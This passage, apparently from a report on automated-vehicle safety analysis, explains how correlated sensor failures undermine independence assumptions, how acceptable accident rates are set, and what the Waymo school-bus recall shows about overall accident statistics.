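| Both miss the car | 5% | 0% | 0.05% |

The camera and the radar have the same overall miss rates as before, but they miss together fifty times as often. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.16, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss together. When misses are rare, even a weak correlation can produce far more joint misses than the product of their individual miss rates predicts.

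Dependence can also make joint failures less likely. If the radar missed cars only in clear weather, and never in fog, the two sensors would never fail together. A designer therefore wants a second sensor that works well where the first one fails, but its average miss rate does not show where its misses occur.

Radar normally copes with fog better than a camera, so a real pair of sensors may do better than this one. But according to the BMW framework, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) sometimes struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car.

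The framework also describes shared causes further along the chain. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the vehicle has less room to stop and needs more. A slippery road can also defeat a fail-safe, because a vehicle that tries to stop after detecting a steering control failure may have too little grip to brake.

#### How much of the result is an assumption

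The BMW framework gives an example in which a vehicle brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, the framework estimates each failure probability as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the pedestrian is

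p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000. Testing the complete system to support the same figure would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the calculation appears to save 99% of the work.

Most of that improvement comes from the independence assumption. If the three sensors together never failed to trigger braking in the 1,000 encounters, the same formula applied to the whole system gives 1/1002, or about 0.1%. The test does not directly support the rest of the improvement, a factor of about 90. If the second sensor's only miss had instead come in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's two misses, the separate counts would still be 0, 1 and 2, but the system would have failed once and the estimate would be 2/1002, or 0.2%.

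For a first analysis only, the framework assumes that the camera, lidar and radar are independent because they work on different physical principles. For the detailed analysis, it recommends measuring each sensor separately for each hazardous scenario and replacing fault trees with Bayesian networks that include shared influences such as rain.

#### Evidence from programs and neural networks

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without cooperating, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, far more than independence would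 predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

Neural networks show the same tendency. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image classifiers with different designs make errors on the same images much more often than their accuracy alone would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

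These studies show that separate development teams and different network designs are not enough to justify multiplying error rates. Multiplying the rates of two detectors that use the same camera requires particularly strong evidence that their errors are independent. None of the studies compared a camera with a radar, which differ more than two image classifiers do.

#### Modelling and testing the dependence

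One way to include dependence is to let the difficulty of the encounters vary. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Berk and others that compares two models of sensor errors. The binomial model treats the errors as independent. In the beta-binomial model, each encounter has its own probability of a miss, drawn from a beta distribution, so an encounter that is difficult for one sensor is difficult for all of them. For two sensors with the same average miss probability p and a correlation of ρ, this gives

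P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 1%, independent sensors both miss in 0.01% of encounters. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 0.11%, eleven times as high.

The formula is easy to use once ρ is known, but the BMW framework points out that engineers must estimate such parameters from failures that seldom happen. Showing that an independence assumption is badly wrong takes far less data than confirming it. In the fog example, if the joint miss rate were 0.05%, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss in 6,000 approaches. Confirming the rate of 0.001% directly would take about 300,000 approaches without a joint miss.

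A team that suspects fog can save more time by testing in fog. It should expect about five joint misses in 100 foggy approaches. These tests will not reveal a shared weakness that nobody has thought of, so the team still needs to compare the two sensors on the same approach in recordings from ordinary driving.

### Starting from an acceptable accident rate

A developer can also begin with the number of accidents that society would accept and divide it among the vehicle's possible failures. The BMW framework requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by a safety factor k, at each level of severity:

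k × injury rate of the vehicle < injury rate of human drivers

In its illustrative statistics, human drivers cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries per billion hours. With k = 2, the vehicle must cause fewer than 75 severe or fatal injuries in the same time.

ISO 21448 offers a way to turn an accepted rate of harm into an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour, which Betschinske and colleagues write as

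R = A / (P(exposure) × P(not controllable) × P(severe harm))

A is the accepted rate of harm, and R is the highest rate at which the behaviour is allowed to occur. Each probability is conditional on the previous condition being met. Suppose the vehicle brakes for no reason. If another vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, cannot avoid a collision in 10% of those, and half of the collisions cause severe harm, one unnecessary braking in 100 ends in severe harm. The vehicle may therefore brake unnecessarily 100 times as often as the accepted rate of harm, and testing this rate requires only a hundredth of the distance.

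This calculation is layers of protection analysis in reverse, dividing instead of multiplying, and dependence can distort it in the same way. Betschinske and colleagues report a further warning from Putze and others that if several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, the team must add their contributions. Giving each kind the whole allowance would permit too many accidents.

The choice of limit can also matter more than the calculation. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average human driver in Germany at about one in 100,000 hours. In one of their simulations, in which the vehicle's planner sometimes responds wrongly to hazards, the probability of an accident exceeds 3% over 9,100 hours. That is roughly a third of the human rate, yet they consider it poor safety. Their model also leaves out accidents that even perfect automation could not prevent, so the comparison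 understates the vehicle's accident rate.

#### What a row and a total leave out

Worksheet rows leave out frequency, so a team with 200 rows may spend as much time on a falling tree as on a stopped car, which is far more common. An overall accident rate accounts for frequency and includes accidents whose causes nobody listed, but it can hide a behaviour that is dangerous in one situation. The figures below are invented.

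| Severe or fatal injuries per billion hours | Human drivers | Automated vehicle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near stopped school buses | 1 | 20 |
| Everywhere else | 149 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 70 |

The vehicle meets the limit of 75 even though, near school buses, it is 20 times as dangerous as a human driver. The total also does not reflect who bears the risk, which here has shifted towards children. Betschinske and colleagues therefore distinguish the average risk to society from the risk in a single scenario, and say that developers must consider both.

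### Waymo and the school buses

A recent Waymo recall shows why a good overall record is not enough. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

In December 2025, Waymo nevertheless recalled its vehicles because of how they behaved around school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a software defect could cause them to slow or stop for a bus and then pass it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo…* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

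Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*. An accident rate would therefore not have revealed the problem, however many miles it covered. A HAZOP could have listed the problem as a row, with "early" as the guide word and "moves off before the bus has finished loading" as the deviation. A child could step out in front of the vehicle, which is serious enough to require action before anyone is hurt.

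The row would not have shown whether the correction worked. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had updated all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in an earlier NHTSA evaluation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess the update and find out what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

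Most incidents came after the update, so it did not eliminate the behaviour, but this doesn't tell us whether the behaviour became less common. Suppose the vehicles had illegally passed 10 buses in 10,000 encounters before the update and 15 in 60,000 afterwards. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, although the rate had fallen from 0.1% to 0.025%. If those 15 incidents had come from only 10,000 encounters, the rate would have risen to 0.15%. To distinguish these cases, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the vehicles met before and after the update, as well as how many they passed.
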